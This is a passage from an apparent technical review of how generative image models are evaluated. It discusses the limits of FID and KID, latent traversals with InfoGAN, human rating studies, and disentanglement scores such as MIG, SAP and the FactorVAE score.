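Chen also measured how often each score distinguished an altered batch from a real one at a false-alarm rate of 5%. FID did best at detecting missing classes. It detected the loss of two of CIFAR-10's ten classes in 93% of trials, and the loss of half of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, in 94%. KID detected a shift in the features' average in 97% of trials on CIFAR-10 and 93% on Tiny-ImageNet, against 67% and 54% for FID. When the features shrank towards their average by 5%, FID detected the change in 8%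 of trials on both datasets and KID in 6% and 5%, close to the false-alarm rate.

Chen designed these tests to show the value of a new score and chose how strong each alteration was, so the percentages don't predict how often FID would fail on real generators. ZID also uses only images, so mixing a generator's codes doesn't change it.

Changing the features also differs from changing a named attribute. Chen altered lists of numbers, and there may be no picture whose features match the altered list. A shift in the average could correspond to a mixture of changes in lighting, background and object, or to nothing a camera could record. Thickening the strokes of every digit would probably change the mean, spread and shape of many feature distributions at once. Chen's table therefore doesn't show how FID responds to thicker strokes, which would have to be tested by changing the strokes themselves.

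### The choice of real images

FID also depends on the real images used for comparison. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) kept the generator fixed and varied the reference dataset. Lee and Pak used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, to make one image for each real image in six datasets, and repeated this at settings from 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally gave better images according to ImageReward, a model used as a stand-in for human judgment.

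On the face datasets CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, FID improved as the images improved. On ImageNet and the captioned-photograph datasets COCO and Flickr30K, FID worsened as the images improved. On the sixth dataset, MJHQ-30K, the result was between these two patterns.

Lee and Pak related this to the reference dataset's density, which they calculated from the distance between each image's features and those of its 80th-nearest neighbour, and its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the features spread. Density accounted for 70.7% of the variation between datasets in how FID changed with the number of steps, and effective rank for 66.1%.

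They also compared FID with precision, which measures how faithful generated images are to real ones, and recall, which measures how much of the real variety they cover. For FFHQ, precision accounted for 98.9% of the variation in FID and recall for 67.2%. For ImageNet, precision accounted for 69.0% and recall for 94.9%. So with a varied reference set, FID can get worse when the images become more faithful but cover less of the real variety.

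Six datasets and one generator are limited evidence for a general rule. The two properties mostly separate the face datasets from the rest, and MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO even though its FID trend was closer to that of the faces. The evidence for dependence on the dataset itself looks stronger, because Lee and Pak also found it with KID and with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Neither Inception nor the Gaussian formula can therefore be the whole cause.

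Haouchat, Ducotterd and colleagues (2026), in *MSW*, saw a similar reversal with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO captions. They compared the images produced after each of the last six sampling steps, as image quality improved from step to step. On the full sets, FID first fell and then rose, while CMMD, a relative of KID that uses features from the image-and-text network CLIP, fell at every step.

### Changes to one visible attribute

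Few tests change one visible attribute and report how far IS or FID moves, but at least one does so for rotation. *On Quantifying and Improving Realism of Images Generated with Diffusion* (2023) rotated four sets of 1,000 generated images. In every set, IS fell, by 3% to 12%, and FID rose, by 8% to 21%. The FID values were between 2,200 and 3,400, far above the usual range, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The test also rotated the whole picture, whereas a pose code should turn the object inside it.

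When Xu and colleagues mixed real images with copies they had shifted or rotated slightly, the scores based on a network's features stayed constant. They considered this correct, since a face generator should not score worse because a face is tilted a little. That is reasonable for a score of realism, but it makes the score a poor check on a code meant to tilt faces slightly. *Swapping Autoencoder for Deep Image Manipulation* (2020) found a similar pattern in a version of FID that compares two single images, which changed more with blur and noise than with shifts and rotations.

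*Wuerstchen* (2023), a paper on a text-to-image model, measured FID between photographs and slightly altered copies. Making the copies 10% darker gave an FID of about 0.1 or less. Moderate JPEG compression gave an FID in the same range as the paper's own generated images. The visible change in brightness therefore raised FID much less than compression that most viewers would overlook.

Haouchat and colleagues removed some fine detail from photographs with a denoising method, then made a second set by adding the same detail to the originals instead. Both changes moved each photograph equally far from its original. FID grew with the amount of detail removed, but it did not grow when detail was added. The researchers also added a faint red-green checkerboard to ImageNet photographs, and FID failed to detect it at any sample size they tried. Inception's resizing step removes more than half of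 the pattern's strength before the network processes the image.

FID did far better when the subject of the photographs changed. Haouchat and colleagues compared all 91 pairs of 14 COCO photograph classes, such as cars and trucks. FID needed several times fewer images than their own pixel-based distance to distinguish the classes, although that distance detected noise, blur and most other small disturbances at much lower levels than FID did.

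In *F?D*, Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023) came closest to testing attribute control. They used a face generator to make 1,427 faces with light skin and short hair, and without hats, glasses, make-up, facial hair or frowns. For each of twelve attributes, they made an edited copy of every face, for example with a hat, longer hair, wrinkled skin or a frown. They then built pairs of face sets that differed only in the share of edited faces, by 0 to 100 percentage points. For each pair, they computed the Fréchet distance with the features of Inception and five other networks, using ten random draws of 1,000 faces.

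With Inception features, the distance responded most to hats and hardly at all to wrinkled or smooth skin, chubby faces or frowning. A separate test blurred one region of the face at a time in real photographs, and heavy blur over the eyes had almost no effect on the Inception distance. With CLIP features, the distance responded to every attribute and every blurred region. Kabra and Balakrishnan plotted the distances as curves, and each network has its own scale, so the results show which attributes affect each network's distance most, but the sizes of the effects can't be compared between networks.

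The size of the effect also depends on how common the attribute is. Suppose one feature is 1 for a face with a hat and 0 for a face without one. If 30% of faces in one set and 70% in the other have hats, the means differ by 0.4 and the standard deviations are equal, so the feature adds 0.16 to FID. If the shares are 0% and 40%, the means still differ by 0.4, but the standard deviations are 0 and 0.49. That adds another 0.24, for a total of 0.40.

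Kabra and Balakrishnan's edits sometimes changed more than the intended attribute. Adding glasses also made the skin more wrinkled, because the editing method had learned to associate glasses with older people, and adding wrinkles made the eyes squint. Part of the effect measured for one attribute may therefore come from another. The squinting makes the weak response to wrinkles more convincing, since the Inception distance rose little even with this extra change.

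A likely reason for the strong response to hats is that ImageNet's categories include several kinds of hat but no facial expressions. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, had already found that ImageNet objects in the background of face photographs strongly affect FID. They also lowered FID substantially, without improving the images, by selecting generated images so that their most likely ImageNet labels matched those of the real images.

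Changing the network that extracts image features can reverse the ranking of two generators. Kabra and Balakrishnan compared StyleGAN2 with a latent diffusion model, using 50,000 generated faces from each. With Inception features, StyleGAN2 had the lower (better) Fréchet distance, at 3.1 against 10.0. With features from a network trained to recognise individual people, the diffusion model had the lower distance, at 6.9 against 17.8.

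A score can also target named attributes directly. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added faces edited to have make-up or a fringe to a dataset of real faces. The paper's attribute scores rose steadily with the share of edited faces. They stayed nearly constant when the same editing tool redrew faces with only the neutral prompt "person", so the rise came from the make-up and the fringe rather than from traces left by the tool. Unlike FID, such scores require someone to list the attributes in advance.

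## Looking at images while one code changes

The most direct way to find out what a code does is to change it and look at the images. Researchers call this a latent traversal. It can reveal attribute control that IS and FID can miss, because the person making the images knows which code value produced each one. The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a value for every code, including the random noise codes.
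2. Pick one code and generate a series of images in which it moves through a range of values, while everything else stays as drawn.
3. Lay the images out in a row, in order.
4. Repeat from several fresh draws, so that each row has a different starting point.
5. Judge whether the same attribute changes along every row, and whether anything else changes with it.

A traversal shows the difference between the two example generators that have the same FID. Suppose c1 moves from -2 to 2, starting from an average digit. In generator 1, the strokes go from two standard deviations thinner than average to two thicker, and the slant does not change. In generator 2, thickness and slant both go from 1.4 standard deviations below average to 1.4 above.

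Some models let a row start from a real picture. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps an image to codes, and a decoder, which turns codes back into an image and so works as a generator. *DARLA* (2017), a reinforcement learning paper, describes encoding several pictures with such a model, varying each code in turn across three standard deviations from its average, and checking whether it controls a single recognisable attribute. This kind of inspection was already the expected way to demonstrate disentanglement.

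### InfoGAN

InfoGAN changes ordinary GAN training in two ways. It splits the generator's input into noise, which has no assigned role, and a short list of codes c, which should capture the main features of the data. It also adds a reward for mutual information between the codes and the image, with a weight λ:

InfoGAN objective = ordinary GAN objective − λ × I(c; image)

Training adjusts the generator to lower this objective, so informative codes help. The exact value of I(c; image) depends on the probability of each code value given an image, which is hard to obtain for a neural network. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated that probability with Q, the extra network that guesses the code from the image. For a code with ten equally likely values, they replaced the mutual information with

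L = ln 10 + average of ln Q(c | image)

Here Q(c | image) is the probability that Q assigns to the code value that produced the image. L never exceeds the true mutual information, and the shortfall is the average KL divergence between the exact probabilities and Q's estimates. If Q always assigns probability 1 to the right value, L is ln 10, or 2.30. If it always assigns 90%, L is 2.20, and if it assigns every value the same probability, L is 0. Raising L improves Q's estimates and makes the generator produce images from which the code is easier to infer. Q shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation.

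For MNIST, the generator received 62 noise numbers, one ten-way code and two continuous codes drawn uniformly between -1 and 1. L reached about 2.30, the maximum for a ten-way code, but L does not measure what the code means. It would also reach 2.30 if the code picked one of ten handwriting styles and left the digit to the noise.

Chen and colleagues used traversals to find out what each code meant. Varying the ten-way code usually changed the digit. They matched each code value to a digit and used the code to classify MNIST digits with a 5% error rate, although training had used no labels. They pointed out a 7 classified as a 9 in one row of their figure. When the same kind of code was varied in an ordinary GAN, the changes in the images had no clear meaning.

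The two continuous codes were interpreted as rotation and width. Low values of the first gave digits leaning left and high values gave digits leaning right, while the second changed the width smoothly. To test whether the codes generalise, both were plotted from -2 to 2, twice the range used in training, and the digits still changed sensibly. The wider range also makes the changes easier to see.

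These codes differ slightly from the ones Chen and colleagues had described as ideal, which were angle and stroke thickness. They found no separate code for thickness. The generator adjusted thickness and stroke style as it rotated or widened a digit, which they considered remarkable because it kept the digits looking natural. For someone who wants to widen a digit without changing its strokes, this adjustment is a side effect, and the rows do not show how large it is.

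### Informative codes that are still mixed

InfoGAN's reward alone does not favour one code per attribute. Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2019) noted in *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* that fully entangled codes can have infinite mutual information with the image. Generators 1 and 2 illustrate the problem because c1 and c2 together determine thickness and slant equally well in both.

Lin and colleagues attributed InfoGAN's reasonable results to practical choices that alter its objective, such as having Q treat the continuous codes as independent of each other once the image is known. Suppose that an image reveals thickness with an error variance of 0.1 and slant with an error variance of 1. The two codes then share 1.55 nats of information with the image in either generator. In generator 1, each code depends on one of the two readings, so a Q that estimates a mean and a spread for each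 code separately can reach the full 1.55. In generator 2, the image determines the sum of the codes much more precisely than their difference, so the codes are correlated once the image is known. The same Q can then reach at most 1.22, so training favours generator 1. This preference disappears if thickness and slant are equally easy to read.

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information*, tested this choice by retraining InfoGAN on MNIST with two continuous codes. With the usual Q, the codes controlled rotation and width, as Chen and colleagues had found. With a Q that assumed a correlation of 0.9 between the codes, neither matched a recognisable attribute, and changing them changed the digit. They judged this by eye from grids of images, but their experiments on three kinds of VAE, scored numerically over ten training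 runs each, supported the same conclusion.

*Unsupervised Discovery, Control, and Disentanglement of Semantic Attributes* (2020) states that maximising mutual information helps control attributes but does not always disentangle them.

### What a row of images can hide

Researchers choose which rows of images to print. For the rendered faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues trained InfoGAN five times and showed, for each attribute, the result that most resembled earlier supervised work. They also used different learning rates and values of λ for the face's pose, elevation and lighting. The rows show that InfoGAN can learn a code for each of these attributes, but not that a single generator learned all three.

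This kind of selection is still common, and some papers disclose it. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) presents "some of the more meaningful traversals we could find" across several VAEs. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) shows the six most sensitive of ten codes because of limited space.

The number of starting points matters too. Suppose that a slant code also changes the digit from one starting point in ten. Five random rows would show no digit change 59% of the time, and ten rows would show none 35% of the time. It takes 29 rows to bring the chance of missing the change below 5%.

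People usually name a code after looking at its images, and different people may choose different names. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked students to label the codes of several MNIST models while using them. The labels for one code were "thickness", "Wide", "width" and "horiz thickness somewhat", and those for a code in another model were "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". The distinction between InfoGAN's reported width code and the thickness code its developers had hoped for therefore calls for caution, because people looking at digits do not reliably tell width from thickness.

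Large side effects are easy to see. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) shows rows of simple coloured scenes in which one code changes only the viewing angle, while another changes several attributes at once, and says that the second is not yet disentangled. Small side effects are harder to see. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) reports successful disentanglement for a code that moves a shadow while "mostly preserving other factors", but gives no number for how much the others changed. On MNIST, where strokes are a few pixels wide, a 10% change in thickness is a fraction of a pixel. A viewer also can't easily tell whether a code tilts a digit by 15 degrees or by 20, which matters if the developer asked for 20.

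The layout of the images can also mislead viewers. Ross and colleagues showed people rows of images in which a shape changed position. People struggled to answer questions about the position when the shape moved from left to right, the same direction as the row, but they answered almost perfectly when it moved up and down.

These problems combine when researchers use rows of images to compare models. *IB-GAN* (2025), whose first version dates from 2018, uses traversals to argue that its model captures attributes of celebrity faces that InfoGAN hardly captures, including the direction a face is turned. Chen and colleagues had shown a traversal of InfoGAN on the same dataset and reported that the model did recover face direction. Neither set of images provides a number that could resolve this disagreement.

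Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, considered traversals useful for spotting a model that has failed to disentangle, but unsuitable for comparing algorithms. A fair comparison would require inspecting traversals for many reference images, training runs and stages of training, which they thought too slow and too subjective. They still regarded inspecting traversals as the only workable option when a dataset's true factors are unknown.

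Looking at the images catches failures that a score can miss. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) found almost perfect scores on a standard disentanglement measure for all its models of simple drawn shapes, but the rows showed that generally only two of five codes were learned well. In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025), rows from a robot's camera images revealed codes that jump instead of changing smoothly. Along one row, a cube is either on the table or in the gripper, with nothing in between.

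### Asking other people

Authors can ask several raters the same questions about every code instead of judging their own images. Voynov and Babenko (2020) did this for pretrained GANs in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*. They studied directions, which are combinations of codes that change together in set proportions. The simplest direction changes a single code.

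Their method searches for directions with distinct effects. It trains a network to predict, from the images before and after a move, which direction was used and how far the move went. It adjusts the directions at the same time to make this prediction easier. On MNIST, one direction initially changed several attributes, including the digit, and gradually came to control stroke thickness.

Eleven raters, all with a background in machine learning or computer vision, then judged the directions. Each rater received ten random starting points and saw, for every direction, one row per starting point with moves from -8 to 8. They judged whether the direction worked consistently across starting points and whether it affected a single, easily interpreted factor. A direction counted as interpretable for a rater only if both answers were yes. The table gives the average share of yes marks.

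| Directions | MNIST | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations of codes | 6% | 0% | 29% | 19% |
| Single codes | 0% | 0% | 22% | 66% |
| Directions found by the method | 47% | 26% | 30% | 69% |

The MNIST result for single codes matches what Chen and colleagues saw in their ordinary GAN. The pattern does not hold for every generator. On ImageNet, raters found most single codes of BigGAN interpretable, although it was trained without an InfoGAN-style reward. On celebrity faces, the method barely beat random directions.

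These marks measure whether a direction has some clear effect, not whether it gives attribute control, because the raters did not check for a requested attribute or amount. A direction that zooms in on the object counts as much as one that thickens strokes. Several directions can also have the same effect. When Voynov and Babenko doubled the number of directions on MNIST from 64 to 128, the number rated interpretable rose from 30 to 59, but they noted that a larger set often contains duplicates.

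A rater can also judge a named attribute. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) showed people pairs of images before and after an edit, for instance to the colour of a bird's beak. People judged how well the edit achieved the intended change and, in a separate question on a scale from 1 to 5, whether it had left unrelated areas alone. These questions cover two parts of attribute control, but a single pair of images doesn't show how the effect grows as a code changes.

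Ross and colleagues tested whether static rows are a good basis for such judgments. They used drawn shapes with five known factors and compared two models, a generator whose codes matched the factors exactly and an autoencoder whose codes were heavily mixed. Online workers saw an image and rows of examples for one code, and guessed whether that code was low, medium or high. With 15 workers per version of the task, no measure clearly distinguished the two models. The task may partly explain this, because participants who thought aloud said they matched pictures without working out what the codes meant. Some questions were also unfair to the good generator. A shape rotated by almost a full turn looks like an unrotated one, so "low" and "high" were nearly identical.

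A more active task worked better. Workers moved a slider for each code to make the generated image match a target, and could skip the target after 30 seconds. They completed 75% of the targets with the well-arranged generator, 51% with a VAE, and 15% with the mixed generator.

Ross and colleagues then ran the task on MNIST, with 45 seconds before a skip and 15 workers per model. Workers completed 51% of targets with InfoGAN, 38% with a plain autoencoder and 73% with a VAE that had learned a separate digit code from labels. The standard deviation among InfoGAN's workers was 31 percentage points, so its lead over the autoencoder could easily be chance. Results also depend on how varied a model's images are, since workers have more settings to search when a model can produce more kinds of digit.

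Human judgment helps here only if the person knows which images came from which code values. In *HYPE* (2019), a standardised human test of realism, people label 50 real and 50 generated images as real or fake, and the score is their error rate. Generators 1 and 2 would get the same expected score, just as they get the same FID.

### Traversals in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use traversals, often alongside a numerical score. *Commutator-Induced Uncertainty in VAEs* (2026) reports disentanglement scores for datasets with known factors, but on celebrity faces it compares its model with a rival by eye. It describes better separation of background colour from skin tone and cites its lower FID (66.27 against 77.59) as further evidence of the improvement, although a lower FID is not evidence about the codes.

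In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) recommend using visual examples to supplement scores, because cherry-picking and random variation can make the examples misleading. In their benchmark for video, audio and other sequences, they copy one attribute at a time from one clip to another. In one pictured case, a model turned a character's hair green instead of purple.

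They also replace the human viewer with a vision-language model, which receives a clip, an attribute and a list of possible values and picks one value. On 100 clips of people talking, its labels matched human labels for sex in every case, for hair colour in 84% and for shirt colour in 63%. On two datasets of simple animated scenes, ranking disentanglement methods by its labels gave almost the same order as ranking them by the true labels. Its errors on shirt colour would still make it unreliable for detecting small side effects in real footage.

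In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) compute numbers from the traversal to summarise how well codes separate without knowing the true factors. The code for a given attribute may be the third in one training run and the seventh in the next, so their method matches codes across runs before combining the results.

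## Scores that compare codes with known factors

Judging a traversal by eye is subjective, partly because ordinary pictures come with no record of their factors of variation. If a program draws the pictures, its settings for each one provide that record, and a score can measure how well a model's codes match those settings.

### Images with recorded factors

The best-known dataset of this kind is dSprites. Kim and Mnih describe it as 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each with one flat shape. Five factors determine each image:

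| Factor | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Shape (heart, oval or square) | 3 |
| Scale | 6 |
| Rotation | 40 |
| Horizontal position | 32 |
| Vertical position | 32 |

Every combination of factor values occurs exactly once (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280), so the factors are independent. A researcher can draw a batch in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary.

The four scores below all need an encoder. A VAE contains one, and InfoGAN's network Q serves as one. A researcher passes dataset images through the encoder and compares the resulting codes with the recorded factors.

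### The FactorVAE vote

Kim and Mnih introduced this score together with FactorVAE, a VAE trained with a penalty on statistical dependence between codes. The score works for any model with an encoder, not just FactorVAE. If a model has a code for scale, that code should stay constant across images with the same scale. The procedure has five steps.

1. Pick a factor, fix it at a random value, and draw a batch of images in which the other factors vary at random.
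2. Encode the images and divide each code by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
3. Find the code that varies least within the batch. This code and the fixed factor make up one vote.
4. Repeat with many batches, and match each code to the factor with which it shares the most votes.
5. Draw new batches and predict the fixed factor from the code that varies least. The score is the share of correct predictions.

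Let V(j, k) be the number of votes that pair code j with factor k. The prediction for code j is the factor k with the largest V(j, k). Kim and Mnih used batches of 100 images and 800 votes. With K factors, random guessing is right 1/K of the time, or 20% on dSprites, which has five factors.

The vote replaced an earlier score by Higgins and colleagues, who had trained a linear classifier to recognise the fixed factor from the average difference between the codes of paired images. Kim and Mnih found a serious flaw in that score. They trained a β-VAE, a VAE with a stronger pull towards independent, normally distributed codes, on dSprites. The model had codes for scale and for horizontal and vertical position but none for rotation, yet it scored 100% on a test that left out shape. The classifier could identify rotation as the fixed factor because that was the only case in which none of the three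 codes stayed constant.

The vote removes this flaw because one code always varies least, even when rotation is the fixed factor. In the β-VAE, that code would be one of the three that already represent other factors, so every prediction for rotation would be wrong and the score would be about 75%. A model that captures scale and horizontal and vertical position, but not rotation or shape, should get about 60% on all five factors. A FactorVAE score of 0.7 on dSprites is only a little better than the score of a model that captures three of the five factors.

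### Mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, wanted a score that does not depend on a classifier. Their mutual information gap (MIG) starts with the mutual information between every code and every factor. For each factor, it then compares the best code with the second-best:

MIG = average over all factors of (I_best − I_second) / H

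Here I_best and I_second are the highest and second-highest values of mutual information for the factor, and H is the factor's entropy, which measures how uncertain its value is before any code is known. If a factor has n equally likely values, H is ln n. Dividing by H keeps the score between 0 and 1.

In this example, an invented encoder has three codes, which we compare with two dSprites factors. Scale has an entropy of ln 6 (1.79 nats), and horizontal position has an entropy of ln 32 (3.47 nats). Code 1 identifies the scale exactly. Code 2 identifies which eighth of the horizontal range the shape is in and whether the shape has one of the three larger sizes. Code 3 gives the exact position within that eighth.

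| | Scale | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Code 2 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| Code 3 | 0 | 1.39 |

The gap is (1.79 − 0.69) / 1.79 = 0.61 for scale and (2.08 − 1.39) / 3.47 = 0.20 for position, so the MIG, their average, is 0.41. Together the three codes identify both factors perfectly, but code 2 repeats some of the information in code 1, and position is spread over two codes. Without the subtraction, the average would be 0.80. Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best value to lower the score both for codes that mix several factors and for codes that duplicate one another.

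However, MIG does not detect when one code holds two factors. If one code had a different value for each of the 192 combinations of scale and position, and the other codes were empty, the MIG would be 1, even though a person moving that code could not change the scale without eventually changing the position too.

MIG also depends on how researchers estimate mutual information. Chen and colleagues used the entire dataset and random samples from the encoder's output, and they treated the shape in dSprites as noise. Later researchers often use the encoder's average output for 10,000 images and sort each code's values into 20 bins. So MIGs from different papers may not be comparable.

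### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, separately measure three properties that a single score would combine. They train one regressor per factor to predict that factor from all the codes. The regressor also gives R(i, j), the importance of code i for predicting factor j. In a linear regressor, R(i, j) is the size of the code's weight. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is how often the trees split on that code.

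Disentanglement is about each code, which should matter for only one factor. The first step is to turn a code's importances into shares:

P(i, j) = R(i, j) / (sum of R(i, ·) over all factors)

D(i) = 1 + sum over all factors j of P(i, j) × log P(i, j)

The logarithm has base K, the number of factors. D(i) is 1 if code i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. With two factors, a code whose importance splits 80 to 20 gets 0.28. The overall score averages D(i) over the codes, weighting each code by its share of the total importance, so unused codes hardly count.

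Completeness measures how close each factor comes to depending on only one code. The calculation is the same, except that the shares are taken over the codes and the base of the logarithm is the number of codes. Informativeness is the regressors' prediction error, so lower values are better.

These scores can disagree sharply with MIG. In the invented encoder, the regressor for scale uses only code 1. If the regressor for position puts 80% of its importance on code 2 and 20% on code 3, each code matters for only one factor, so disentanglement is 1 even though the encoder's MIG is 0.41. Completeness is 1 for scale and 0.54 for position. Code 2 also contains information about scale, but the regressor for scale doesn't use it, so the importances don't reflect it.

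The scores also depend on the choice of regressor. Eastwood and Williams compared four methods on rendered images of a teapot that varied in azimuth (its angle around the vertical axis), elevation and colour. With a linear regressor, InfoGAN scored 0.75 for disentanglement and an ordinary VAE scored 0.67. With random forests, the scores were 0.91 and 0.86. InfoGAN had the lower prediction error with the linear regressor (0.23 against 0.37), but the VAE had the lower error with random forests (0.09 against 0.13).

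### Separated attribute predictability

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, proposed the separated attribute predictability (SAP) score. It predicts each factor from one code at a time and, like MIG, compares the best code with the second-best:

SAP = average over all factors of (S_best − S_second)

For a continuous factor, S is the squared correlation between the factor and the code, which equals the share of the factor's variance that a straight-line fit on the code explains. For a categorical factor, S is the accuracy of a classifier that places thresholds along the code. S is 0 for codes that barely vary.

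Kumar and colleagues designed SAP because the score by Higgins and colleagues did not match what they saw in traversals. On dSprites, one of their own models beat a β-VAE on that score, 98.7 to 95.7, but the β-VAE's traversals showed clearer separation. SAP matched the traversals, at 0.55 for the β-VAE and 0.19 for the other model. The same β-VAE turned every shape into a hazy blob, so a model can have a high SAP and still produce poor images. Kumar and colleagues also noted that one code can hold two factors without lowering SAP, which is also true of MIG.

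### The four scores on mixed codes

The digit generators with mixing angle θ, which all have the same FID, show how much the scores differ. Suppose an encoder returns exactly the codes that produced each digit, and the known factors are stroke thickness and slant.

| Mixing angle θ | FactorVAE score | MIG | Disentanglement (linear regressor) | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (generator 1) | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
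| 10° | 100% | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| 30° | 100% | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 45° (generator 2) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The MIG column uses readings with the same random error as before and divides by 1.20 nats, the most that the codes can carry about either factor. The disentanglement column assumes a linear regressor without any penalty on its weights.)

Each score separates generator 1 from generator 2, but the scores differ for generators between the two. At 30°, raising c1 by one thickens the strokes by 0.87 standard deviations and changes the slant by 0.50. The FactorVAE score is still perfect, because c1 varies less than c2 in every batch with a fixed thickness, and the vote doesn't depend on the size of the difference. The disentanglement score falls fastest because it uses the weights, 0.87 and 0.50, while SAP uses their squares, 0.75 and 0.25.

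So a perfect FactorVAE score does not establish attribute control, and a low disentanglement score can come from a modest amount of mixing.

### InfoGAN-CR

Lin and colleagues added a second reward to InfoGAN, meant to favour one code per attribute. They called it a contrastive regularizer and named the result InfoGAN-CR. During training, the generator makes two images that share the value of one randomly chosen code, while the other codes differ. A further network, H, looks at the pair and guesses which code the images share. Training adjusts both H and the generator to make the guesses more accurate:

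InfoGAN-CR objective = ordinary GAN objective − λ × L − α × Lc

L is InfoGAN's lower bound on mutual information, and Lc is the average logarithm of the probability that H assigns to the right code. With five codes, blind guessing gives an Lc of ln(1/5), or about −1.61, and perfect recognition gives 0. Lc is high only if each code has a distinct, noticeable effect.

Lin and colleagues start with easy pairs, in which each of the other codes differs by at least 1.9, and later drop this minimum to 0. Switching from easy to hard pairs gave a significantly higher FactorVAE score than using either setting throughout.

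The new reward does not determine which attributes the codes should follow. In generator 2, two digits that share c1 have the same sum of thickness and slant, and two that share c2 have the same difference. H could learn to recognise these patterns as well as it recognises equal thickness. Any advantage for natural factors must therefore come from which patterns are easier for the networks to learn, in line with the impossibility theorem.

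Lin and colleagues report a FactorVAE score of up to 0.90 for InfoGAN-CR on dSprites, with an average of 0.88 over 50 runs in their table. Their improved version of plain InfoGAN averaged 0.82. Nie, Karras and colleagues later reran InfoGAN-CR with its default settings for *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning* (2020) and got 0.853, against 0.713 for a β-VAE. They also tested Info-StyleGAN, which adds InfoGAN's reward to StyleGAN, a GAN design for high-resolution images.

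| Model | FactorVAE score, Lin and colleagues | FactorVAE score, Nie and colleagues | MIG, Lin and colleagues | MIG, Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.63 | 0.713 | 0.21 | 0.132 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.731 | 0.45 | 0.174 |
| FactorVAE | 0.83 | 0.764 | 0.40 | 0.175 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.88 | 0.853 | 0.37 | 0.270 |
| Info-StyleGAN | not tested | 0.840 | not tested | 0.290 |

(β-TCVAE is the model that Chen and colleagues introduced together with MIG. It penalises dependence between codes, as FactorVAE does. Lin and colleagues took the β-VAE and β-TCVAE figures from earlier papers.)

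InfoGAN-CR has the highest FactorVAE score in both comparisons, so that result looks solid for dSprites, but it does not have the highest MIG in either. MIG values are unstable, with 0.45 and 0.174 for the same type of model on the same dataset. Differences in training and in how MIG is calculated could both contribute. The spread between runs is also large, with standard deviations in the rerun of 0.046 for InfoGAN-CR and 0.095 for the β-VAE.

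Lin and colleagues tuned their models' settings using the true factors of dSprites, which they noted is impossible for real photographs. They also proposed ModelCentrality, a way of choosing a model without labels. The InfoGAN-CR models chosen this way averaged 0.92.

### Twelve thousand models

Most papers that introduce a disentanglement method report that it beats earlier ones on some of these scores. Locatello and colleagues checked how much of this depends on the method. They trained six kinds of VAE on seven datasets, four standard ones and three variants of dSprites with coloured shapes or disturbed backgrounds. For each kind, they tried six strengths of the penalty meant to encourage disentanglement, and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting values. This made 6 × 7 × 6 × 50 = 12,600 models,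 all with the same network design and ten codes. They fixed the settings in advance.

On average, the kind of VAE explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Together with the strength of the penalty, it explained 59%, which leaves 41% for the random seed. A model with a bad setting and a good seed often beat one with a good setting and a bad seed, and no method was consistently best. A paper that reports one good model, or compares two methods on a few seeds, therefore gives little evidence that one method is better.

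Kim and Mnih found a similar problem with InfoGAN, which the large experiment did not include. They retrained it on MNIST and looked at five randomly chosen runs. The continuous codes sometimes changed the digit, and different values of the ten-way code sometimes gave the same digit, so the codes did not reliably separate digit, rotation and width.

The large experiment also compared six scores with one another: the FactorVAE score, the score by Higgins and colleagues, MIG, SAP, the disentanglement score of Eastwood and Williams, and modularity, which measures whether each code shares information with only one factor. All except modularity ranked the models in a similar order on dSprites and two of its variants, but agreement was only mild on the other datasets. MIG and the disentanglement score agreed especially well, and so did the FactorVAE score and the score by Higgins and colleagues.

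Scores that agree on average can still disagree widely about individual models. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the experiment to over 14,000 models and singled out two whose traversals looked about equally good. The first had a MIG of 0.66 and a disentanglement score of 0.77, while the second, which arguably looked slightly better, had a MIG of 0.33 and a disentanglement score of 0.94. The study groups MIG and SAP as tests of whether each factor is captured by one code, and the FactorVAE, modularity and disentanglement scores as tests of whether each code captures one factor.

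It is therefore hard to choose a model when the true factors are unknown. Locatello and colleagues tested whether quantities that need no labels, such as how well a model reconstructs its input, could replace the disentanglement scores. They found some correlations but no dependable pattern.

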